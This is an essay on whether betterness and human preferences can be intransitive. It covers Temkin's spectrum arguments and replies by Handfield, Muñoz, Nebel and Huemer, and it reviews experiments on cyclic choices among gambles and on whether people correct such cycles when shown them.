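Only Alan exists in both worlds 1 and 2, and he is better off in world 1. Only Betty exists in both worlds 2 and 3, and she is better off in world 2. Only Chico exists in both worlds 3 and 1, and he is better off in world 3. So world 1 is better than world 2, world 2 is better than world 3, and world 3 is better than world 1.

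Kraut finds it natural for standards to shift in this way. He imagines a baseball league in which team A always beats B because of its pitching, B always beats C because of its batting, and C always beats A because of its strategy. "All things considered" need not refer to the same standards in all three comparisons, though we may assume it does. Kraut thinks that betterness must at least be asymmetric, meaning that A and B can't each be better than the other, because the standards can't change when only one pair is compared.

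Handfield argues that betterness can be transitive even if value is comparative. If what is better depends on the available options, we should hold those options fixed when we test for transitivity. In the Mere Addition Paradox, Temkin judges A better than B, B better than A+, and A+ at least as good as A, in each case assuming that only those two populations are available. These judgments don't settle how the populations compare when all three are available. For any fixed set of options, betterness may still be transitive, and then at least one option will be no worse than any other.

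Handfield adds that if a new option can change how two others compare, it might reverse their ranking. Population A could be better than B when they are the only options and worse when A+ is also available. Anyone who expects betterness to be transitive across different sets of options should presumably expect it to be asymmetric across them too, and the essentially comparative view does not guarantee that. Temkin holds in his *Reply to Horta* (2014) that betterness is asymmetric on both views of value.

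Handfield is right that comparative value doesn't guarantee a cycle within one menu, but he hasn't shown that there are no such cycles. Seeing all 26 pains together doesn't obviously stop someone from thinking that A is better than B, that every later step makes things worse, and that Z is better than A.

### Fixed values that still cycle

The internal aspects view may not guarantee transitivity either. Handfield invented a relation that ranks two objects by height if their heights differ by at least two inches, and otherwise by weight. Suppose three objects are 11, 12 and 13 inches tall and weigh 5, 4 and 3 pounds. The 11-inch object outranks the 12-inch one and the 12-inch one outranks the 13-inch one, both by weight, but the 13-inch object outranks the 11-inch one by height. This cycle occurs even though each object's height and weight are the same in every comparison.

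Temkin's argument from the internal aspects view to transitivity relies on three assumptions: that the better thing is the one with the higher value, that a thing's value stays the same whatever we compare it with, and that we can order values like numbers. Muñoz questions the third, arguing that a value could have several fixed dimensions and still produce cycles if we combine the dimensions in some way other than adding them up.

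Counting the dimensions on which each option is ahead would do this, as it did for May's students choosing between marriage partners. Muñoz thinks this is a poor rule for value because it ignores how far ahead an option is. He finds a different rule more plausible. If two populations differ in quality of life by 99 points or more, the one with the higher quality is better. Otherwise, the one with more total wellbeing is better. He applies this rule to a series of 100 populations. The first has 10¹¹ people with a quality of life of 100. Each later population has ten times as many people and a quality of life one point lower, so the last has 10¹¹⁰ people with a quality of life of 1.

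The second population is better than the first because it has almost ten times as much total wellbeing. Each later population is better than the one before it for the same reason. But the first is better than the last because they differ by 99 points in quality. Each population's quality and total wellbeing are the same in every comparison.

Muñoz admits that his rule is simplistic. The first population is better than the last, but the last is better than the second because those two differ by 98 points. One point of quality therefore determines whether 10¹¹⁰ lives decide the comparison or count for nothing. A gradual rule might be easier to believe, and Muñoz leaves the search for one open. His examples establish that fixed values don't guarantee transitivity, but not that betterness ever cycles.

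Temkin gives an example from his own house. He could spend $800 on a fireplace for his den, $1,100 on a double-sided one that would also heat his study, or do without. The double-sided one seemed worth the extra $300 and the single one worth $800, but $1,100 seemed too much for something he would rarely use. Muñoz thinks this may be a case of fixed dimensions, cost and comfort, that don't simply add up. Kraut suspects that Temkin just didn't know how often he would use a fireplace or what else he might do with the money. If so, the right information would have removed the cycle. That explanation isn't available for the spectrum argument, where the description includes the intensity and duration of every pain.

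In an earlier article, *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* (2022), Muñoz considers a view that violates transitivity without a strict cycle. It comes from the philosopher John Taurek, who denied that it is better to save more people just because there are more of them. Suppose a dose of a drug can save either Betty, who needs all of it, or Aaron and Alex, who need half each. On Taurek's view, saving Betty is neither better nor worse than saving Aaron and Alex, or than saving Aaron alone. But saving Aaron and Alex is better than saving Aaron alone and wasting half the drug. Muñoz treats the cases where neither option is better as ties, which makes betterness intransitive. If we treated them as gaps, like the one between law and music, transitivity would survive.

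### Whether the meaning of "better" settles it

John Broome thinks none of these examples could succeed, because transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than". If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl, and Broome thinks all comparatives work this way. Michael Huemer argues that "better" means "has a higher degree of goodness" and that a thing's degree of goodness is a property of that thing alone. Transitivity follows from these two claims if degrees of goodness form an order.

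Temkin accepts Broome's use of the word. But he says there is another important sense of "better", in which A is better than B if there is most reason, from an impartial perspective, to rank A above B in light of everything relevant to that comparison. Whether this relation is transitive depends on what the reasons are, which can't be settled by definition. Muñoz's examples also challenge Huemer's argument, because a property that a thing has on its own may have several dimensions, so its degrees may not form a single order.

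Kraut goes further than Temkin. He finds it more doubtful that transitivity is true by definition, or that we can know it without looking at any cases, than that some small trade-offs are worth making or that some large ones aren't. The claim about transitivity is much more ambitious than the two about trade-offs, which are modest.

Temkin's reply is sufficient for idealised values, because we want to know which options an informed person would have reason to prefer. If "better" is transitive by definition, the better option in that sense may not always be the one the person has most reason to prefer.

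### Looking for the mistaken judgement

If betterness is transitive, something else in the argument must be wrong. *Defending Transitivity against Zeno's Paradox* (Binmore and Voorhoeve, 2003) argues that the premises don't conflict. It compares the argument to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise, in which Achilles seems never to catch up because he has to complete an endless series of ever shorter stages.

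Carlson explains the comparison in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*. The premise about steps may mean only that, for each pain, there is some small reduction in intensity that a longer duration would outweigh. The reductions could then shrink at every step, so that intensities of 51, 34.3, 26 and so on approach 1 without ever reaching it. In that case, no finite series leads from agony to a hangnail.

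On the limited scale in the table, A has a badness of 50. A slightly less intense pain is worse than A if it lasts long enough, and the same is true of that pain and every later one. But the badness must keep rising from 50 and can't exceed the intensity, so the intensity can never fall as low as 50. Each step makes things worse, Z is better than A, and betterness is still transitive.

Carlson repairs the premise by reading it as the claim that one fixed reduction works for every pain. If that reduction is one point, 99 steps lead from a pain of 100 to a pain of 1. He finds this reading as plausible as the original. He also points out that the reductions can't shrink forever if people can distinguish only finitely many levels of pain, and that one can skip the general premise and give a convincing series instead.

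The repair succeeds, but it also shows what someone could deny. On the limited scale, a million years of pain at 80 is worse than pain at 79 of any length, even a billion years. Most people would say the billion years at 79 is worse. Anyone who wants to keep both transitivity and the end judgement has to accept a ranking like this somewhere in the series, or say that some of the pains can't be ranked.

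Handfield prefers to say that some can't be ranked. He thinks the step judgements are the weakest part of the argument, because the end judgement is a single verdict about a stark contrast, whereas the step judgements all have to be true together. If someone were 97% sure of each of the 25 steps, and the chances were independent, they should be only about 47% sure that all of them are true. The chances aren't independent, since one general thought supports every step, but relying on 25 judgements is still riskier than relying on one.

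Handfield imagines a man who accepts most of the steps in the series of twelve but can't choose between several years of flu and a longer migraine. The man keeps whichever he already has, even if offered a small payment to switch. This gives him a gap like the graduate's. But if it were his only gap, transitivity would require him to think the migraine better than the flu. He would think the migraine better than the sprained ankle that follows it, and each later experience better than the next, down to the mosquito bite. He would also think the mosquito bite better than torture, and torture better than the experience after it, and so on until the series reached the flu. He therefore needs at least two gaps. Handfield can't say where they should be, but he points out that Temkin doesn't say which three experiences violate transitivity either.

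Huemer thinks the end judgement is mistaken. He argues that we often judge how bad something is by how much aversion we feel, and that our aversion doesn't grow in proportion to large numbers. A billion years of discomfort doesn't feel a thousand times worse than a million, so we may badly underestimate how bad Z is. This is a good reason to distrust judgements about periods as long as 34 million years. It is a weaker reason to distrust judgements about Handfield's shorter series, where the durations are much easier to imagine.

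### When a series runs from bad to good

Nebel argues that some judgement must be wrong, even if we can't tell which. He uses a series of lives that each contain both pain and pleasure. The first life contains a year of agony and about 100 million years of mild pleasure. At each step, the pain becomes slightly less intense but lasts twice as long, and the pleasure becomes slightly more intense but lasts half as long. The last life contains about 34 million years of mild pain and three years of ecstasy.

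Someone who accepts the original cycle should think each of these lives is worse than the one before, because the changes in duration outweigh the small changes in intensity. But they also think no amount of mild pleasure makes up for agony and no amount of mild pain cancels out ecstasy, so they should think the first life is bad and the last is good, and therefore that the first is worse than the last.

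Nebel then adds the principle that anything worse than something bad is bad. If the first life is bad, so is the second, then the third, and so on to the last. But the last life was supposed to be good. This reasoning doesn't use transitivity. To keep the cycle, one has to say that something good can be worse than something that isn't good, or that nothing is good or bad at all.

Nebel defends his principle by pointing out that other adjectives work the same way. Anyone taller than a tall person is tall by the same standard. Temkin offers hairiness as a possible exception. If we keep adding hair to a head while spreading it less evenly, each head may seem hairier than the last until we reach one with a bald patch six inches across. Nebel replies that if the amount of hair helps to make one head hairier than another, it should also help determine whether a head is hairy at all.

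He also appeals to desire. He can understand how someone might have intransitive preferences, but not how someone could want one thing, prefer a second thing to it, and yet not want the second.

The principle is also a problem for Handfield's gaps. Suppose the first life is bad and the second is neither better nor worse than it. If the second were not bad, it would surely be better than the first, so it must be bad too. Badness therefore passes from one life to the next across a gap, just as it does across a step. Handfield could reply that the two lives aren't comparable at all, but this is hard to believe when they are so similar. Nebel tentatively suggests that the explanation is vagueness, as in the heap puzzle. There may be no clear point at which the lives stop being bad, but it doesn't follow that they are all bad.

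Nebel's principle allows some cycles. It requires only that either all of the things in a cycle be bad or none of them be, and a matching principle sets the same requirement for good things. A cycle among three good jobs like Mr. S.'s would satisfy both.

Huemer has an argument that would rule out such cycles too. Applied to the 26 pains, it compares two collections: A, C, E and so on up to Y, and B, D, F and so on up to Z. Replacing A with B, C with D, and so on up to Y with Z turns the first collection into the second. Each replacement is for the worse, so the second collection must be worse than the first. But replacing B with C, D with E, and so on, and finally Z with A, turns the second collection back into the first. Each of these replacements is also for the worse, so the first collection must be worse than the second. Each collection is then worse than the other, which is impossible.

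This assumes that making every part of a collection worse makes the whole worse. Someone might deny this if one person suffers all the pains, because how much a pain matters may depend on what else that person goes through. Giving each pain in a collection to a different person avoids that problem. After both rounds of replacements, the same thirteen pains exist as at the start, but different people have them, and each round made everyone worse off. To get a contradiction, we must also assume that it doesn't matter who suffers which pain. Most people would accept this about strangers, so anyone who believes in cycles has to give up something else that is very plausible.

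### What an informed person would prefer

Suppose betterness can cycle, and the 26 pains are an example. Someone who knew exactly what each pain was like, and always preferred the better of two, would prefer A to B, B to C, and so on through Y to Z, but would also prefer Z to A. More information or reflection would give them no reason to change any of these preferences. If we required their idealised preferences to be transitive, we would have to record at least one of them incorrectly.

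This person would still need some way to choose. Handfield objects that if every option is worse than some other option, a rule that looks for an unbeaten one gives no guidance, and choosing torture at random would be as reasonable as choosing anything else. Carlson avoids this problem by proposing that the self-torturer choose the highest setting he prefers to every lower one. Handfield replies that this rule gives a special status to 0, where the dial happens to start. Kraut is less worried, because he thinks we can fall back on a second-best standard when our best one produces a cycle. In his example, someone deciding which of three baseball teams to buy might choose the one that scores the most runs. This kind of fallback settles what to do without requiring anyone to deny their preferences.

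If betterness can't cycle, and the pains can all be ranked, at least one of the 26 judgements is mistaken. As with Mr. S.'s jobs, each possible reversal puts a different option at the top. If we reverse the judgement about A and Z, the best option is a year of agony. If we reverse the one about Y and Z, it is 34 million years with a hangnail. If we reverse the one about M and N, it is about 8,000 years of pain at 9% of the original intensity. All three orders are transitive, and the spectrum argument gives no reason to favour any one of them.

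Experts disagree about which judgements to revise. A total utilitarian would reverse the end judgement, while Handfield would give up some of the steps. Anyone who uses a fixed rule to make another person's preferences transitive therefore takes a side in this dispute on that person's behalf. If the person hasn't agreed to the rule, this overrides their preferences and could lead to choosing a year of torture.

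Even if betterness is transitive, this supports transitive preferences only where one option is better than the other. Suppose Mr. S.'s three jobs are on a par in Rabinowicz's sense, so that it is permissible to prefer either job in each pair. Then no job is better than another, and he could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without being wrong about what is better. In such cases, a defender of transitivity has to rely on the money pump or some other argument about preferences themselves.

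## Whether people's preferences are intransitive or only noisy

Mr. S. is invented, and it is hard to show that real people have preferences like his. People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so someone whose three choices form a cycle may have made a slip or changed their mind. May's 17 students compared each pair of marriage partners only once, so we can't tell whether they would have given the same answers again. Psychologists and economists have since asked people the same questions many times, but they still disagree about how to interpret the results.

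### When the majority of choices forms a cycle

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who offers his advisor a choice between two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each 20 times out of 30. She is just choosing the place closest to where she teaches that day, even though her choices look like a cycle.

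| | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | alumni centre | library | coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library | coffee shop | alumni centre |
| Friday | coffee shop | alumni centre | library |

The advisor's choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, long the standard test in this field. Let P(x, y) be the probability that someone chooses x over y. The condition requires that if P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least 1/2, then P(x, z) is too. The advisor chooses the alumni centre over the library and the library over the coffee shop with probability 2/3 each, but the alumni centre over the coffee shop with probability only 1/3. As with Condorcet's three voters, the majorities form a cycle even though every underlying ranking is transitive.

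Regenwetter and colleagues prefer a test that allows a person's ranking to change, called the triangle inequality:

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

The advisor passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Now suppose another advisor chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. He satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but his total is 1.1, so he fails. If he had a transitive ranking on every occasion, he would lack each of the first two preferences at most 10% of the time. He would then have both at least 80% of the time, and would choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least that often, rather than 70% of the time.

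To work out a person's idealised values from choices like these, we need to know why the choices vary. If the person has one fixed ranking and sometimes makes mistakes, repeating the questions removes most of the noise. Suppose they choose wrongly 20% of the time. If we ask about each of three pairs once, their answers will form a cycle about 16% of the time. If we ask about each pair nine times and take the majority answer, this falls to about 2%.

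Averaging doesn't work for the first advisor, because more repetitions would only make her apparent cycle look more certain. We would have to record what she wants each day, or notice that she always wants the nearest place.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) provided the best-known evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in equal steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell. He expected people to overlook the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance of winning when comparing the first gamble with the last. From 18 volunteers he selected eight who seemed prone to cycles. Each compared every pair 20 times, with other gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. Most of the eight violated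 weak stochastic transitivity, and Tversky concluded that intransitive preferences can be consistent and predictable under the right conditions.

In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data with a more suitable statistical method and found that only one of the violations was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues later tested the same data against the triangle inequality. Six of the eight people violated it at least once, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. Even that result could be due to chance, because Tversky had picked these eight for their apparent cycles.

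Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. The students compared an updated version of Tversky's gambles, a second set with equal average payoffs, and a third set with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. They again saw each pair 20 times. Of the 54 tests (18 students, three sets each), only two showed a significant violation, both from the same student. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three.

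This is good evidence that Tversky's gambles don't reliably produce cycles, but it doesn't establish that the students' preferences were transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data. The students also had to choose one gamble each time, even if they were indifferent or couldn't rank the two.

### Gambles designed to produce cycles

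Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, looked for gambles that would produce more cycles. They gave 100 students 11 sets of three gambles and asked about each pair twice. One set consisted of:

- X: a 2/3 chance of £15, otherwise £3
- Y: £10 for certain
- Z: a 1/3 chance of £27, otherwise £5

In the first round, 59 of the 100 students chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, which is the direction of cycle that regret can produce. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more would make the opposite choice in each pair, and so would cycle in the other direction.

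A ranking that changes but is always transitive can't easily explain so many cycles. If someone picked one of the first advisor's three rankings at random before every choice, they would complete the cycle (2/3)³ of the time, or about 30%. No other mixture of transitive rankings produces a cycle in one direction more often.

Butler and Pogrebna also compared students who often changed their answers between rounds with those who rarely did. Excluding one control set of gambles, the 51 more consistent students averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, and the other 49 averaged 4.6. If the cycles were mostly noise, we would expect the less consistent students to make more of them.

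In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, Birnbaum (2020) argued that the older tests can find intransitivity where there is none and miss it where it exists. Suppose a third of people prefer gamble X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, another third have the opposite cycle, and the rest rank X first, Y second and Z third. Then two-thirds of people choose X over Y, two-thirds choose Y over Z, and two-thirds choose X over Z. The group passes both tests, although two-thirds of its members have cyclic preferences.

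Conversely, mistakes can make someone with transitive preferences fail the triangle inequality. Suppose someone always ranks the gambles X, Y, Z from best to worst but chooses wrongly 5% of the time between X and Y and between Y and Z, and 25% of the time between X and Z. Their total is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which exceeds the limit of 1.

In Birnbaum's model, each person keeps the same preferences throughout the experiment but sometimes answers by mistake, at a rate that can differ for each pair of options. Asking every question twice lets researchers estimate these rates. If the error rate for a pair is e, a person will give two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), so if answers differ 20% of the time, the error rate is about 11%.

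After allowing for mistakes, Birnbaum found convincing evidence of cyclic preferences in three of the 11 sets. The estimated rates in those sets were 51%, 34% and 38%, and the average estimate for this cycle across all 11 sets was 18%. But the model fitted the £10 set above poorly. In that set, 33 students made the cycle in the first round but not the second, while only 13 made it in the second but not the first. Between rounds the students had ranked all three gambles together, which may have changed some of their preferences.

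In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021), Birnbaum presented each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. Most of the 22 participants had transitive preferences, but seven showed cyclic preferences at least part of the time. In a later study, 220 students chose between gambles from four of Butler and Pogrebna's sets, and the estimated rate of cyclic preferences was only about 3%. Some people seem to have cyclic preferences about these gambles, but the estimates differ too much to tell how common they are.

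### Using response times

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses the speed of people's choices to separate preferences from noise. When two options are close in value, people usually take longer to choose and make more mistakes. So if noise causes most cycles, most cycles should include at least one slow choice.

They applied this idea to two existing datasets about gambles, each with a single prize and a stated chance of winning it. Clintin Davis-Stober and two colleagues collected the first, in which 60 people faced 20 pairs of gambles 48 times each. Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues collected the second, in which 30 people in a brain scanner faced 10 pairs 20 times each.

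As a preliminary check, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues called a comparison fast if the person's average time for it was below their median time for all decisions. In the first dataset, people violated weak stochastic transitivity in about 21% of possible cycles, and 54% of those violations involved only fast choices. In the second, they did so in about 15% of possible cycles, and 90% of those violations involved only fast choices. These results make noise a less likely explanation but don't rule it out, since people can also make mistakes quickly.

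Their stricter method builds on *Time will tell* (2018), in which Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Nick Netzer used response times to identify preferences they assumed were transitive. The newer method drops that assumption and gives each comparison between x and y a strength, which is positive if the person prefers x and negative if they prefer y. Each time the person chooses, noise that averages zero raises or lowers this strength. They choose x if the result is positive and y if it is negative, and they choose faster the further the result is from zero.

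Now suppose that, whatever time limit we set, the person chooses x within the limit at least as often as they choose y within it. In the model, a choice within a given limit is one whose momentary strength exceeds some size s. So for every s, a momentary preference for x stronger than s must be at least as likely as one for y stronger than s. The average momentary strength is

∫₀^∞ [Pr(strength > s) − Pr(strength < −s)] ds,

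which can't be negative if the expression in brackets never is. Because the noise averages zero, this average is the strength of the underlying preference. The person therefore prefers x or is indifferent, and if x is strictly ahead at some time limit, they strictly prefer it.

Choosing x over y most of the time isn't enough to show that someone prefers x. They might choose x 12 times out of 20, but slowly, while most of their fast choices are for y. If faster choices reflect stronger preferences, a few strong preferences for y could outweigh many weak ones for x.

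Alós-Ferrer and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people from the second dataset. The prizes are in laboratory dollars, worth one euro cent each.

| | Chosen gamble | Rejected gamble | How often | Do response times confirm the preference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 26 | $500 at 29% | $475 at 32% | 55% | yes |
| | $475 at 32% | $450 at 35% | 80% | yes |
| | $450 at 35% | $500 at 29% | 60% | no |
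| Participant 27 | $400 at 41% | $425 at 38% | 65% | yes |
| | $425 at 38% | $450 at 35% | 90% | yes |
| | $450 at 35% | $400 at 41% | 60% | yes |

Participants 26 and 27 both violate weak stochastic transitivity, but only participant 27 has what Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call a revealed transitivity violation, a cycle in which response times confirm every preference. Noise could still explain participant 26's violation.

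The method identified people's preferences in an average of 57% of comparisons in the first dataset and 77% in the second. It identified every preference needed to check a possible cycle in 21% of cases in the first dataset and 54% in the second. In those cases, the identified preferences violated transitivity an average of 19% of the time in the first dataset and 14% in the second. Individual violation rates ranged from 2% to 40% in the first dataset and from zero to 50% in the second.

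Fatigue and time pressure don't seem to explain the results. The rates were similar in the first and second halves of the sessions, and in the first dataset they were almost identical with a four-second limit (19.0%) and without one (19.2%).

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model combining transitive preferences with noise can explain these violations. Within their framework, that is true if we know how often and how quickly a person would choose each option in the long run, but we see only a limited number of choices. For example, Participant 27 chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one 12 times out of 20, and someone tossing a coin would choose the $450 gamble at least that often about 25% of the time. The procedure checks whether one option stays ahead in the estimated response times, but doesn't calculate how likely that is to happen by chance. Some of the revealed violations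 could therefore be chance results.

The method also treats a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference. Someone who follows a rule of thumb, such as taking the better chance of winning whenever the prizes look similar, might choose quickly and consistently without caring much about the difference. For idealised values, we would want to know whether they still endorse the rule once they see the choices it leads to.

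### Small trade-offs that don't add up

Participant 27 twice gives up $25 of the prize to raise the chance of winning by three percentage points. But when offered the two trades combined, $50 for six points, the participant keeps the $50.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues find this pattern in many of the most frequent cycles. In the first dataset, the cycle with the highest rate of revealed violations involved an 11/24 chance of $20.35, a 10/24 chance of $21.62 and a 9/24 chance of $22.89. People preferred the first gamble to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first. The method identified all three preferences in 48 cases, and in 28 of them the preferences formed this cycle. In other cycles, people do the opposite, accepting a slightly lower chance of winning for a slightly larger prize several times and then refusing the combined trade.

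These cycles resemble spectrum arguments, but they take only two or three steps and the stakes are a few dollars or less. At least two ways of comparing gambles could produce them. *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) contrasts these two. In the first, people choose by one feature unless the gambles differ too little on it to matter. In the second, they weigh the differences on every feature against each other, and a difference of $50 may count for more than twice as much as a difference of $25.

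The two explanations have different implications for idealisation. A person who had overlooked the $25 differences might change an answer after noticing that they add up to $50. Someone who had weighed them all along would learn nothing from the addition, and might still think each small trade worthwhile and the large one a bad deal. We can't tell from the choices and response times alone which explanation fits participant 27.

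### Changing how the options look

Some cycles depend on how experimenters present the options. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (*Psychological Review*, July 2026) describes three experiments, one of them a preregistered replication. Each choice appeared on a single display, and the analysis followed the method that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. Adherence to transitivity was much higher when the presentation made each option easier to assess as a whole, though some participants still violated it. *Violations of choice transitivity depend on “within-attribute” vs. “within-alternative” processes*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, reports more violations when the display grouped information by attribute than when it grouped the same information by option.

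A display grouped by attribute would show Mr. S. the two ranks side by side and then the two salaries, which would encourage him to compare the jobs feature by feature, as May's students may have done. A display grouped by option would describe one job in full and then the other, which would encourage him to give each job its own overall score. If those scores stay the same, his preferences cannot form a cycle.

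This gives us a way to reduce cycles without changing anyone's answers for them. We can show people the same options in both layouts and see which preferences persist. But the layout that produces more transitive answers may not better reflect what people want. If Mr. S. says that seeing each job as a whole helped him notice what he cared about, we have good reason to use the answers he gave in that layout. If he says it hid a comparison that mattered to him, recording only those answers would misrepresent his preferences.

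Suppose participant 27 repeats the same cycle of three choices for weeks, whichever way we lay out the gambles. More repetition would then only confirm the cycle, and changing the layout wouldn't remove it. To make the preferences transitive, we would need a reason to think one of them was mistaken, or the participant would have to decide to change one. None of these experiments provides either, because the researchers inferred preferences from repeated choices and didn't ask people what they thought of the cycles.

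## What people do when shown their own inconsistencies

Someone who discovers a cycle in their own preferences may conclude that one of those preferences was a mistake. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, described a similar experience in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In 1952 he attended a meeting where the French economist Maurice Allais presented a puzzle about gambles. The table below explains the puzzle with a draw from 100 numbered tickets, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) does.

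| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Like many people, Savage preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. But the two gambles in each pair pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so only the other 11 tickets can give a reason to prefer one. On those 11, gamble 3 is identical to gamble 1, and gamble 4 to gamble 2. When Savage saw this, he switched to preferring gamble 3 over gamble 4 and wrote, "I have corrected an error". He granted that preferences are subjective and so in one important sense can't be wrong, but he thought "in a different, more subtle sense they can be".

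His correction concerned a principle about gambles, not transitivity, and he was not a neutral judge, since the principle was part of his own theory. The principle also didn't determine which preference he should change, since he could have made his preferences consistent by coming to prefer gamble 2 to gamble 1 instead.

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon tested whether business executives would react as Savage had. The executives made some choices, read arguments for and against five principles of decision theory, discussed the principles with MacCrimmon for about half an hour, and could then revise their choices (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, 2020). Most of their choices agreed with the principles either at the start or after the discussion. Tversky likewise found in 1969 that students who had made intransitive choices endorsed transitivity when someone pointed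 out the conflict.

Other researchers worried that MacCrimmon had talked the executives into it. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave people written arguments about the principle Savage had used, without any discussion, and few changed their choices. Benjamin and colleagues see a trade-off in all such studies. The more thoroughly an experimenter explains a principle, the more pressure people feel to accept it. But if the experimenter explains too little, someone who seems to reject the principle may not have understood it.

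### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to reduce the pressure by letting people choose their own rules before any conflict arose. The experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

Participants first saw 18 rules, one at a time, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles. One rule, transitivity, would choose A over C for anyone who chose A over B and B over C. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. If the experimenters drew the transitivity rule for payment, anyone who had selected it would play the gamble it picked, for a prize of up to $30.

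The list also included the opposite of transitivity, a rule that would choose C over A, to catch people who agreed with every rule or just wanted to avoid making decisions. Transitivity appealed to 83% of participants, and its opposite to 11%.

Participants then made 33 choices between gambles. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked some of these choices because people often break the rules on them. Of the participants who had selected transitivity, 43% broke it at least once. Wanting to follow a rule didn't seem to make people more likely to follow it. Across the six main rules, people broke the ones they had selected 30% of the time and the ones they hadn't selected 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

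Finally, participants saw each rule they had broken next to the choices that broke it. They could change any of the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything alone. This is what they did about transitivity and its opposite:

| | Transitivity (41 violations) | Its opposite (22 violations) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 66% | 0% |
| Dropped the rule | 5% | 50% |
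| Left everything as it was | 17% | 23% |
| Changed their choices but still broke the rule, or changed their choices and dropped it | 12% | 27% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation a mistake if the person wouldn't keep it after understanding the rule and what it implies. By that standard, about two-thirds of these transitivity violations were mistakes.

The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of transitivity, which is easier to satisfy by accident than the opposite rule. Reversing any one of the three choices in a cycle makes them transitive, so someone who felt they ought to change something and picked a choice at random would seem to have corrected a mistake. Only one of the three possible reversals turns a ranking into a cycle. But this bias doesn't explain why people dropped the opposite rule in half of the conflicts and transitivity in only 5%.

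The violations may also have been unusually easy to give up. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, point out that in two of the three tests of transitivity, one gamble was clearly better than the others, with a higher average payoff and less risk. Anyone who broke the rule there had probably not been paying attention. The other test used a price list, which typically asks people to choose between a gamble and a series of rising sums of money. Someone who takes $6 over the gamble but the gamble over $7 has a cycle, since they presumably prefer $7 to $6. Many people who switched back and forth like this corrected their answers when they saw the conflict. None of these cases is much like that of Mr. S., who has a good reason for each of his three preferences.

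### Checking the result

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data from this experiment. The original analysis gave more weight to people who had broken several rules and treated several answers from one person as independent. After correcting both problems, Bayle and colleagues asked, for each of the six rules, whether people were more willing to change their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite. They found good evidence of this for only two rules, one of them transitivity. They conclude that people see violations of transitivity as mistakes.

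They recruited 451 new participants online to test the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that had held up along with transitivity. They didn't retest transitivity, because too few people select the opposite rule and then break it. The rule they tested requires someone who picks an option from a menu of three to pick it again when one of the other two is removed. Sen's polite guest, who always takes the second-largest piece of cake, breaks it.

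The new participants were also more willing to change their choices to fit this rule than to fit its opposite, but the effect was much smaller than in the original laboratory data. On average, people who had selected the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The original figures were 71% and 17%. Part of the drop may be due to online participants paying less attention, since 51% of them selected the opposite rule. Even so, the original figure of 66% for transitivity may not replicate in other settings.

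### A new design and a different answer

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the original experiment made the rules look too attractive and gave people little reason to break them. They ran a modified version at the University of Bonn, with 237 people in the main analysis.

| | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the rules | "rules" | "choice assistants" |
| Included opposite rules | yes | no |
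| Gambles used to test transitivity | two sets with a clearly better option, and a price list | two sets in which avoiding regret can lead to a cycle |
| Who could revise | people who had selected a rule and broken it | everyone |
| How they revised | one conflict at a time | all choices related to a rule at once |

In this version, 68% of people selected transitivity and 28% broke it at least once. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing transitivity and changing their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person ended up not endorsing it and their choices still broke it. They put most other combinations, such as endorsing the rule while keeping choices that broke it, in a separate category because their meaning was unclear.

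Of the 41 people whose violations of transitivity could be clearly classified, 30 (73%) had violated it intentionally and 11 by mistake. This is nearly the reverse of the earlier result.

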